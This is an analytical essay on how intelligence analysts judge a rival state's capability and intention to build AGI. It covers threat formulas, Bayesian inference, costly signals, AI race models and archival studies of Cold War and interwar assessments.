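# Capability and intention in assessments of a rival state's AGI programme

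## What capability and intention mean in strategic assessment

Strategic assessment is the branch of intelligence and policy analysis in which analysts judge what other states could do and what they are likely to do. Analysts have long treated these as separate judgements. American and British estimates of the Soviet Union in the late 1940s covered capabilities and intentions under separate headings. The US National Security Act of 1947, as amended, defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons.

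The same distinction between capability and intention applies to current arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. An assessor may find that a rival state has advanced chips, many good engineers and leaders who make ambitious speeches about AI. The chips and engineers are evidence about whether the state could build AGI, and the speeches are rather weak evidence about whether it intends to.

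Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached.

### The vocabulary

In 1956 the CIA devoted an early issue of its in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, to the word "capabilities". In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, the CIA's Abbot Smith defined a capability as a course of action, or a faculty for development, that lies within an actor's capacity. He distinguished gross capability, which leaves out opposition, from net capability, which accounts for it. An estimate that Communist China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina was gross, because it left out anything the United States might do to stop them. The judgement that China could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed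 it was net. In AI, a state's gross capability is what it could train if it could buy any chip on the market. What it could train under another state's export controls is closer to its net capability.

For an AGI programme, capability means what a state could build within a stated time, given its resources, knowledge and access to inputs. A state that cannot train a frontier model this year might be able to in four years, once a chip plant now under construction opens, so "it can" and "it can by 2030" are different claims that need different evidence.

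Equipment is only part of capability. *Blind Spots* (White, 2024) examines why the United States misjudged the will to fight in Afghanistan and Ukraine. It argues that intelligence agencies and their customers concentrate on weapons and foreign leaders' intentions while neglecting the will of the troops and the population. A chip count similarly leaves out whether the people who hold the chips can make them work together.

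Intention is harder to define. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term for the ways a state expects to act in a wide range of future contingencies. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, added that these are seldom specific, worked-out plans, and that a state may not know how it would act under given conditions. Keren Yarhi-Milo uses a narrower sense in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), her study of how governments read their adversaries. She defines perceived intentions as beliefs about the adversary's foreign-policy plans with regard to the status quo, and distinguishes them from motives, the reasons for wanting to keep or change the status quo. She also sorts adversaries into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power, and a status quo state wants only to keep its position. Between them is the opportunistic state, a useful category here,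 which would like a change in its favour and may have contingent plans for one, but will not act on them when it looks likely to lose a lot by doing so.

Intention is distinct from motive, decision and declared aim. Suppose a government's motive is its dislike of depending on foreign software, and its intention is to have a domestic frontier model within five years. It makes a decision when the cabinet approves a budget and orders a ministry to begin. Its declared aim, announced by the president, is to lead the world in AI. Each of these can exist without the others. The same motive could lead to a much cheaper plan to adapt foreign open models, and the president could give the same speech under either plan.

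### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intention into one line:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the defence analyst's adage "threat = capability × intent" to Singer's paper. The adage leaves out that Singer's formula describes a perception of threat, based on estimates of capability and intent. That perception can be high when the danger is small.

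In an invented example, an assessment scores two rivals from 0 to 1 on capability and intent, then multiplies the scores to estimate threat. State A has a capability of 0.8 and an intent of 0.1, which gives 0.08. State B has a capability of 0.4 and an intent of 0.9, which gives 0.36. State B therefore appears four and a half times as threatening as State A, although it has half the capability.

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates rather than adding them, the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero, however large the other is. This suited Singer's subject, disarmament, because he proposed to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that in the Cold War the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent instead. The weapons remained, which is a reason to doubt that the product ever quite reached zero. Multiplying also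 means that halving capability lowers the threat exactly as much as halving intent.

Multiplying capability by intent requires both to be measured on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, and nobody has a unit for intent. This matters when the errors are large. Suppose analysts can place State A's capability between 0.7 and 0.9 but its intent only between 0.05 and 0.3. With intent held at 0.1, the product ranges from 0.07 to 0.09. With capability held at 0.8, it ranges from 0.04 to 0.24, so better satellite pictures of State A's factories would hardly narrow the estimate.

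The assumption most likely to fail is that analysts can score capability and intention independently. If the scores are probabilities, the first is the chance that a state can act, and the second must be the chance that it will act *if it can*. But analysts watching a state that lacks the means see only how it behaves without them. A state's will also affects its means. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, recall that through the 2010s many analysts dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI because they assumed that China would be unwilling or unable to bear the trade-offs. China then adopted sweeping industrial policies and was ready to accept "good-enough" production standards, and Chinese firms went on to make 7-nanometre chips at home. The analysts' low estimate of China's resolve had lowered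 their estimate of what it could build.

The formula also has no term for the target. Australia's Parliamentary Library calls threat relational because it depends as much on who or what is under threat as on who poses it. A state with no AGI programme would presumably worry more about a rival's than a state with a comparable programme of its own would.

### Why analysts judge the two separately

Large military capabilities usually take years to build, and building them leaves physical traces such as factories, test ranges and power lines. Governments have based defence plans on this. The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* describes how Australia, from the mid-1970s to 2020, expected 10 to 15 years' warning of a major threat. Intelligence agencies would notice conditions deteriorating, and the government would then expand its forces. The assumption had limits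 even for conventional arms. Australia stopped relying on timely warning in its 2020 Defence Strategic Update, which the Parliamentary Library quotes as saying that regional military capabilities were growing and that states could deploy them quickly.

Intentions can change faster than capabilities, because a new leader can reverse them in a day and a current leader can change his mind. Smith warned that a nation's objectives shift even when its government does not, and that nations often pursue several conflicting objectives at once. He noted that few people would have predicted that Tito would turn against Stalin, that the Germans would support Hitler, or that the United States would abandon isolationism.

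Intention may also be hidden or not yet formed. If a government has not decided whether to pursue AGI, no intercepted document can reveal its decision. When an intention does exist, the evidence usually supports several readings. Jervis compares the problem to looking with one eye at a ball of unknown size. A nearby golf ball, a more distant baseball and a still more distant basketball can all make the same pattern on the retina. An observer who guesses wrong has not distorted the evidence. He says such cases are rare in vision but frequent in international politics, where deception adds to the noise.

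Judgements of capability and intention rest on different evidence, and combining them into a single verdict hides which one is weak. A policymaker who reads that a threat is "moderate" cannot tell whether the rival is able but uninterested or eager but years away from being able, and these situations call for different responses. In the early Cold War, American and British estimators largely agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions, and keeping the two judgements separate at least let them see where they disagreed.

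People who study intention disagree about how much to trust a leader's words. The usual advice is to discount talk and look for costly signals, which are actions that a state with other intentions would find too damaging to take. Bick and Potter think that US intelligence has discounted talk too heavily. They point to Vladimir Putin, who described his aims in Ukraine for years before he acted on them. But they limit their claim, because Putin also assured President Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea and, days before he invaded Ukraine, told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull back troops. In their view, leaders' statements are a fair guide to ultimate aims but a poor guide to timing and means. This makes the statements less useful for assessing an AGI programme, since timing and means are much of what an assessor wants to know.

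### The rule "plan against capabilities"

Smith describes a strict school of military doctrine that avoids guessing about intention. It requires a commander to treat every enemy capability as if the enemy were sure to use it, and to prepare for them all. One reason for the rule is that instructors can teach people to judge what a nation *can* do, while predicting what it *will* do rests partly on what Smith calls divination and luck. Another is that wrongly leaving out an enemy option is worse than wrongly including one, because the commander may lose his force.

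A similar rule entered US planning in 2001, when the Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review adopted a "capabilities-based model" that focused more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary would be or where the war would occur. The Pentagon claimed in the review that this broadened the strategic perspective. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) argues that it instead narrowed the perspective and offered false clarity, because it gave up on identifying adversaries and countermeasures in advance.

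Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever followed the strict rule. Any sizeable nation is physically capable of far more harmful acts than a government can prepare for, so a national estimate has to leave most of them out. He allowed a course of action to be called unlikely if it would serve none of the nation's objectives, run against the political, moral or psychological compulsions on its rulers, or have consequences that made it unprofitable. As a safeguard, he would reject many capabilities "as improbable but none as impossible", and he kept the gravest in view however unlikely they were. He thought a deliberate Soviet war with the United States highly improbable, but said that no estimate on the Soviet Union would omit its capability to fight one. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, took a similar middle position, arguing that the intelligence officer should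 report enemy capabilities and, where the evidence allows, how likely the enemy is to adopt each.

Planning against capabilities alone can waste money and, less obviously, lead a state to make preparations that do harm. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits Raymond Garthoff's list of fallacies in judging Soviet intentions, notes that options designed for the worst case may be ineffective, or have serious negative consequences, when a state applies them to a lesser threat.

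The rule can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. If two states each plan against what the other could do, every precaution by one gives the other more to plan against. Two governments could end up racing to build AGI this way even if both would prefer to go slowly.

Whether a rivalry works like that depends on the rival's intentions, which the rule tries to set aside. In Jervis's account of the Cold War, some theorists saw a spiral of mutual fear and recommended restraint, while others saw an aggressor and recommended deterrence. He argues that their disagreement was over Soviet intentions rather than their general view of international relations, their values or their methods. A planner who refuses to estimate intention still has to choose between restraint and pressure, and that choice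 will rest on an estimate of intention whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Four combinations

Treating each judgement as simply high or low gives four cases. The right-hand column is hypothetical.

| Capability | Intention | Historical case | What it would mean for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Russia's preparations against Ukraine, autumn 2021 | Ample compute and a funded order to build AGI |
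| High | Low | Britain and the conquest of Iceland, in Smith's example | Ample compute, used mainly to apply existing AI |
| Low | High | Russia and leadership in AI | An ambitious government that cannot train a frontier model |
| Low | Low | Indonesia and an attack on the Australian mainland, as Australian planners saw it in 1971 | No frontier developer and no plan to create one |

Britain could have taken Iceland in the 1950s, and US interests would have suffered if it had. Smith says that American estimators did not worry about this because the conquest would have served no British objective they knew of, at least in peacetime. This case is the best of the four at showing what the strict military rule would require if anyone applied it.

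Russia's intention in 2021 was harder to read than it seems in hindsight. US intelligence foresaw a large Russian assault, but Bick and Potter report that it did so after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Putin's essay on Russian and Ukrainian unity, published that summer, had raised alarm without convincing analysts that an invasion was imminent. White's study suggests that American analysts read Russia's intention correctly but still misjudged the will to fight.

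In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world. Writers on AI rivalry often cite the remark as a sign of intent. More than eight years later, Bick and Potter described Russia as lagging as a serious competitor in advanced technology and noted that it had lost talent in key sectors under sanctions. Even rating Russia's intention as "high" is generous, because the remark shows how much Putin thought was at stake but is thin evidence of a plan, a budget or a decision.

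For AGI, the two high-capability cases are the hardest to tell apart. A state that has the means but has not decided to use them (a condition nuclear specialists call latency) may look from outside much like one that has decided and is keeping the decision secret.

### What makes AGI harder to assess than missiles

Rival states lack a shared definition of AGI, whereas they agree on what a missile is, it has a measurable range and payload, and foreign radars can often track its tests. Negele and colleagues find the term "AGI" useful but concede that people dispute it, use it inconsistently and sometimes reject it, with some preferring "transformative AI". The Chinese term translated as "AGI" can also mean general-purpose AI. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a rival's laboratories and still disagree about whether the rival is pursuing AGI.

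A loose definition also leaves room for mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival sees and values things as the analyst's own side does. Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that what one side thinks of as a punishment the other may consider a reward. His model was Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character whose enemy "punishes" him by throwing him into the brier patch, where he wants to be. An American analyst who believes that AGI will decide the balance of power may assume that Beijing believes it too, and may interpret every Chinese data centre on that basis. A sceptical analyst can make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing is sceptical too.

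No one has an agreed list of steps for building AGI. Engineers in several countries have known for decades how to build a ballistic missile, so an assessor can check how many of the steps a state has completed. For AGI, Negele and colleagues instead ask whether compute, data or algorithms would block further progress, and they estimate a plausible window of 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, with substantial uncertainty. Any estimate of a rival's capability includes all of that uncertainty, in addition to uncertainty about the rival itself. The lack of a known method also weakens the idea that capability changes slowly and visibly, which holds fairly well for chip plants and power stations but less well for a better training method that a small team can devise indoors. Bick and Potter cite the performance of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, as a case in which technical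 progress surprised observers.

The inputs are general-purpose as well. Chips that could train a frontier model can also run translation services, recommend videos or simulate weather, and a government may want many of them for those uses alone. Buying them therefore reveals less about a state's plans than buying missile guidance units would.

Much of the work on AGI happens outside government. Bick and Potter contrast the Cold War, when nuclear weapons came out of state laboratories that intelligence agencies could target, with the present, when companies, investors, universities and regulators drive advances in AI. A company may set out to build AGI while its government has decided nothing, or has decided only not to interfere. An assessor then has to estimate both the company's and the state's intentions, and how readily the state could use the company's resources for its own purposes.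 Bick and Potter describe strong party-state control over the networks that connect capital to innovation in China, which suggests that the government could do this fairly quickly if it chose.

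## What formal reasoning says about inferring one from the other

An analyst usually has better evidence about a rival's data centres than about its cabinet meetings, and so may try to infer what the cabinet has decided from what the state has built. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when that inference is sound and how far it should move an estimate.

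### When capability is evidence of intention

In its odds form the rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1, the evidence does not change the estimate.

In an invented example, an analyst starts with a probability of 0.2 that a state is running a crash programme, meaning an all-out effort under state direction to build AGI as fast as possible. The alternative is ordinary commercial growth, in which companies add computing capacity because customers pay for it. She looks for a national boom in data-centre construction and for a single very large cluster of chips under the state's direct command.

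| Observation | Probability under a crash programme | Probability under commercial growth | Revised probability of a crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boom | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| No boom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| State-commanded cluster | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| No such cluster | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

For the boom, she multiplies 0.2 by 0.9 to get 0.18 and 0.8 by 0.6 to get 0.48, then divides 0.18 by the total of 0.66 to get 0.27. A crash programme would almost certainly produce a boom, but the boom hardly changes the estimate because commercial growth would probably produce one too. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The cluster is less likely than the boom under a crash programme, since the state might spread the work over several sites, but it raises the estimate to 0.71 because there are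 few other reasons to build it.

If there is no boom, the probability of a crash programme falls from 0.2 to 0.06, because such a programme is hard to imagine without a lot of new computing capacity. With these numbers at least, a survey of data centres is better at ruling out a crash programme than at establishing one.

The least secure figure in the table is the 0.05 probability that a state would build such a cluster without a crash programme. It has to cover every other reason for building one, including weapons simulation, codebreaking and prestige. If that probability were 0.25, the revised probability of a crash programme would fall from 0.71 to 0.33. The starting probability matters about as much. Reasoning correctly from the same evidence, a sceptic who began at 0.05 would end at 0.34, and a believer who began at 0.5 would end at 0.91.

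Statesmen have long used the same test without the arithmetic. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, says that states pay special attention to actions they think a satisfied power would not take. A new railway or port alarms neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain it. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms could be for. Jervis warns that such inferences often fail, because states underestimate how much they threaten others and so misjudge what a frightened rival would think it needed.

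A state's inaction can also mislead. If export controls stop a rival from buying advanced chips, it won't buy them whether or not it wants a crash programme. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the lack of purchases is not evidence about its intention either way.

### Counting capability twice

Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, and an analyst can easily misuse it by counting evidence of capability twice. Suppose she scores a rival's capability at 0.8 and has no separate information about its plans. She reasons that nobody collects so many chips without meaning to use them, so she also scores intent at 0.8 and reports a threat of 0.64. Her intent score contains no information about intent, and she has simply squared capability. If she had scored capability at 0.4, the same reasoning would have given a threat of 0.16, a quarter of the original figure. Under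 Singer's formula, halving capability should only halve the threat if intent stays the same.

Evidence of capability may still change her estimate of intent, but only by as much as the likelihood ratio justifies. If her only evidence is the data-centre boom, her estimate of intent rises from 0.2 to 0.27 and the product is about 0.22, roughly a third of the figure she reported.

Related reports can produce the same error. Suppose ten satellite reports describe ten new data centres, and the analyst treats each as independent evidence with the boom's likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.94. But if one wave of commercial investment produced all ten sites, the later reports add little to the first, and her probability should have risen only to about 0.27.

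The inference can also be circular. An analyst might hear ambitious speeches and conclude that such a determined government must own more chips than anyone can see. If analysts then cite the larger estimate in the next assessment as proof of determination, both judgements rest on the speeches, with no new evidence about the chips.

### Costly signals

A large literature supports the usual advice to look for costly signals. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) defines such a signal strictly, as a message that, in some contingencies, costs the sender something as a direct result of sending it. His clearest example is building arms. He adds that spending below a threshold, which is related to how much states could value the issue, is generally uninformative as a costly signal, a condition that matters for AI.

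James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make its signals credible. It can sink costs by spending money up front that it will not recover, as when it mobilises troops, or it can tie its hands, for instance by making a public threat that would embarrass its leader at home if he backed down. Andrew Kydd applied the same logic to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A state can show that its aims are limited by making a concession that would be too dangerous for a state planning aggression. The cuts in Soviet forces that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 are the kind of concession he means.

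AI spending is a poor costly signal because much of it pays for itself. If a state spends $10 billion on a cluster and expects to earn $9 billion by renting it out, the signal has cost $1 billion. Observers who go by the $10 billion will overestimate the state's resolve. Withholding a cluster from paying customers is better evidence of resolve, as is spending on secrecy, which slows research and has little commercial return.

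Signals of restraint raise a similar problem. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states are not yet in a race. Governments invest relatively little in cutting-edge systems, talent still moves between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models are open-weight, meaning anyone can use their published trained parameters. The paper argues that all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race. This is the right form of argument, but some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. A leader that publishes a model gives up its lead, but a developer in second place has less to give away and may gain users, so its open releases are weak evidence that it has stopped trying to catch up.

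The evidence on the United States is mixed by the same standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. The paper treats this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture, despite its talk of winning. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably be reluctant to allow such sales. But it might still allow them for the revenue, or because it expects them to keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, and an observer in Beijing has to consider both possibilities.

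Talk alone can still convey intentions, however. Trager's main case is from 1876, when Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not guarantee neutrality. Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, even though the reply had committed no resources and staked no public reputation. Trager's explanation is that a threatened state may arm, seek allies or strike first if it believes the threat, so a state that does not care much about an issue has a reason not to threaten. But talk alone conveys nothing when the two sides' interests are wholly opposed.

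In his model, a highly resolved state may also hide its resolve to catch the other side unprepared, even when revealing it would have avoided a war. Similarly, a government that had decided on a crash AI programme would know that announcing it might bring tighter export controls and a rival programme. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a state has made no such decision. An open declaration is slightly informative because the state making it has accepted the reaction it may provoke.

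### Telling one posture from another

Jervis (1978) asks the more basic question of whether a state that wants only security would build different things from a state that wants to expand. If it would, states that want only security can recognise each other, get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. If both kinds of state buy the same equipment, observers can infer little from it about which kind bought it.

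Statesmen between the world wars argued about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that some cases were clearly on one side or the other, even if no precise line divided them. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and heavy mobile guns are most useful to an attacker. But context can change how a weapon should be classified. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

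He combines this question with whether attack or defence has the advantage, which gives four possible worlds. The worst is when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the postures apart, so satisfied states have to behave like aggressors. When defence has the advantage but the postures still look alike, a state cannot infer its neighbour's intentions from the *kind* of weapons it buys. The amount it spends is still important evidence, although high spending may come from fear. When the postures differ, states at least get some warning if attack has the advantage, and he calls the situation doubly stable if defence has it.

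The closest equivalent in AI to attack having the advantage would be the first developer of AGI being able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could. A competitor only slightly behind might still resist, and followers can narrow the gap by stealing a model or training their own systems on its outputs. If they are right, states have time to watch what a rival does before responding. Otherwise, being able to tell a crash programme from a commercial one becomes critical.

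Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that observers could distinguish a project to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks, from most civilian AI work. They accept that the military and civilian uses of AI in general are nearly indistinguishable, and that AI will spread through both the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors would have to look at so much that they would learn other secrets. But a superintelligence project, they argue, would stand out because under present methods it would need the very largest data centres and identifiable AI chips. They add that this may change if developers learn to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms shrink the training runs.

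The size of a data centre would show that a project could be aiming at superintelligence, which is a finding about capability. It would not establish intention, because commercial companies also want the very largest data centres to train general models for sale. To learn about intention, an observer would need features that a commercial laboratory has no use for, such as military guards, a ban on outside customers, or state orders that take chips away from profitable work. Even purely civilian use is only moderately reassuring, since an owner can move many of the same chips from serving customers to training a new model far faster than a navy can turn coastal guns into battleships.

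### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Sebastian Rosato goes further than any of these authors, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's current intentions, let alone future ones. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to conceal them. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence such as a state's ideology, institutions, arms and past conduct, and Rosato holds that each is compatible with both peaceful and hostile plans.

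Charles Glaser and Kydd were among the scholars who answered him in the journal *International Security*. Both had argued in earlier work that a state's choices carry information whenever states with different aims would tend to choose differently. On that view, showing that evidence is compatible with two hypotheses settles little. In the invented example above, the state-commanded cluster has a probability of 0.05 under ordinary commercial growth, so the two are compatible, but observing the cluster still raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.71. An estimate of 0.71 is well short of confidence, but a government might reasonably act on it.

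Much of the dispute is therefore about whether leaders need to be confident of a rival's intentions, as Rosato asks, or only to learn something about them, as his critics ask. For AI, his pessimism fits general measures of computing capacity, where the likelihood ratio is close to 1, better than it fits a documented order to a ministry. His point about the future is also hard to answer. If AGI is several years away, accurate evidence that a rival has no crash programme today may be out of date before the technology arrives.

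### Models of an AI race

Formal models of AI races mostly assume an answer to this problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability within a fixed range and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams value their own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus their "enmity", so at full enmity losing is as bad as a disaster.

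In one example, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win by going just below 0.5. That gamble is worth about 0.5, while conceding is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The runner-up therefore gambles, and the leader has to cut its own safety. Gambling stops being better than conceding only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2. The runner-up would then have to drop to 0.1 to win, and conceding is also worth 0.1. In general, when capabilities are known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 gives 20 per cent.

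If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they cannot take more risk in response to a narrow capability gap. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when the teams know nothing and averages about 67 per cent when they know every team's capability. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* describes it as surprising that information increases the risk. More teams and more enmity can also increase the risk.

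That is awkward for intelligence agencies, because it suggests that a better estimate of a rival's capability could make both sides less safe. But the model assumes that every team races. No team can withdraw, wait, inspect a rival's precautions or sign an agreement. The result therefore describes the effect of knowing about capability once everyone intends to race, and does not help an analyst find out whether a rival intends to. Later work, including *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, extends the question about information to competition between states.

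*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such games. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the maximum private risk varied across three treatments. The experiment examined whether people respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and its main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe development. Participants in a stylised game differ greatly from a cabinet. But if governments behave similarly, a rival's haste may reflect its belief that it is losing rather than a settled plan, and an analyst who reads the haste as fixed intention will expect it to continue after the gap has closed.

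Katzke and Futerman treat the rival's intention as central. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project, the developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever did control it could overturn the developer's own political order. They therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one holding back.

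Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 10*q* and racing has one of 1 + *q*, so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is at least about 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing. The analyst who found the state-commanded cluster, and so put that probability at 71 per cent, should still advise restraint. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be racing.

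Katzke and Futerman rely heavily on the assumption that states are well informed. That means assuming the rival believes superintelligence would be decisive, which is part of what an assessor is trying to find out. They note that if America's adversaries had not "woken up" to superintelligence, the United States would have no reason to race against them.

They also give a numerical case in which a rational state does race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It counts either outcome as the worst possible, so it builds. The 20 per cent could combine a 50 per cent chance that China is able to build such a system with a 40 per cent chance that it would do so if able. If the second figure were 15 per cent instead, the combined risk would be 7.5 per cent,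 which is below the risk of building, and the rational choice would be not to build, even though nothing about the technology or China's capability had changed.

### The premise about the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing to build AGI into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or is likely to. The first three could be true and the fourth false, in which case, they say, there would be no urgent need to race. A government convinced that AGI is near and dangerous in the wrong hands therefore still has to show that a rival is trying to build it.

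An advocate of racing can reply that the rival's intention does not matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the advocate's view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so an estimate of the rival's intention would not change the decision. Whether a state needs to know its rival's intention therefore depends partly on whether it faces this game or the trust dilemma.

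They respond by revising the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race would be so dangerous, and the lone racer's prize from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate. Racing alone then brings no more than mutual restraint. They ask readers to consider the order of the numbers, not their size. Even so, a state loses nothing by racing if the rival holds back, and gains by racing if the rival races. On that table alone, any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice.

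Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival would hold back with a probability of 0.8 if the state does, but only 0.4 if the state races. With the revised payoffs, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. Restraint would lose this advantage if the rival's decision were already fixed. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a condition they think is unrealistic. They also recommend cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to make a rival less likely to race.

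A rival's intentions are harder to assess because the assessment itself may change them. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. A forecast that China will race could then come true because Washington acted on it, and it would seem to have been right all along.

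Analysts can leave out the option of mutual restraint without ever weighing it. In a 1903 memorandum, a British army planner compared the outcomes of building railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and concluded that the advantage lay, on balance, with the British line. Jervis points out that the planner never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

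## What archives show about past assessments of rivals

Bayes' rule describes how an analyst should reason about a rival. Government files, usually opened decades later, show historians how analysts and leaders actually reasoned, and sometimes whether they were right.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

For her 2013 study, Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She studied three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American assessments of the Soviet Union under the Carter administration from 1977 to 1980 and the second Reagan administration from 1985 to 1988. In each case, she asked what evidence people used to judge the adversary's intentions.

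She tested three answers. Under the *behaviour thesis*, observers look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, quitting a binding international institution or signing an arms control agreement. Under the *capabilities thesis*, they look at the adversary's forces, and treat a build-up as a sign of hostility and a cut as a sign of goodwill. Opinions should therefore shift when the adversary signs an arms control treaty if the behaviour thesis is right, but only when its forces actually shrink if the capabilities thesis is right.

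Yarhi-Milo's own *selective attention thesis* holds that leaders favour evidence that fits their beliefs and vivid evidence, above all their impressions of foreign leaders they have met. Such impressions can sway them even though a foreign leader can act friendly without giving anything up. Intelligence services favour what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons, because they can count and track these for years. Global Policy's *Book Review* of her 2014 book on the same cases describes another thesis she tested, that observers infer intentions from military doctrine. That thesis did not explain the differences between leaders and intelligence services either.

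The Carter administration fits Yarhi-Milo's thesis well. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although Soviet forces were growing and the figures would have helped his case. He concluded from Soviet involvement in Ethiopia that Moscow had a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were only taking an opportunity, and he still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion changed Carter's mind, however. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to his sense that Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met in Vienna six months earlier, had betrayed him personally.

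US intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in those years too, but they all based their arguments on the military balance. Those that thought the Soviet Union was strong and confident expected it to become more aggressive, while those that thought it was weaker expected its aims to be more moderate.

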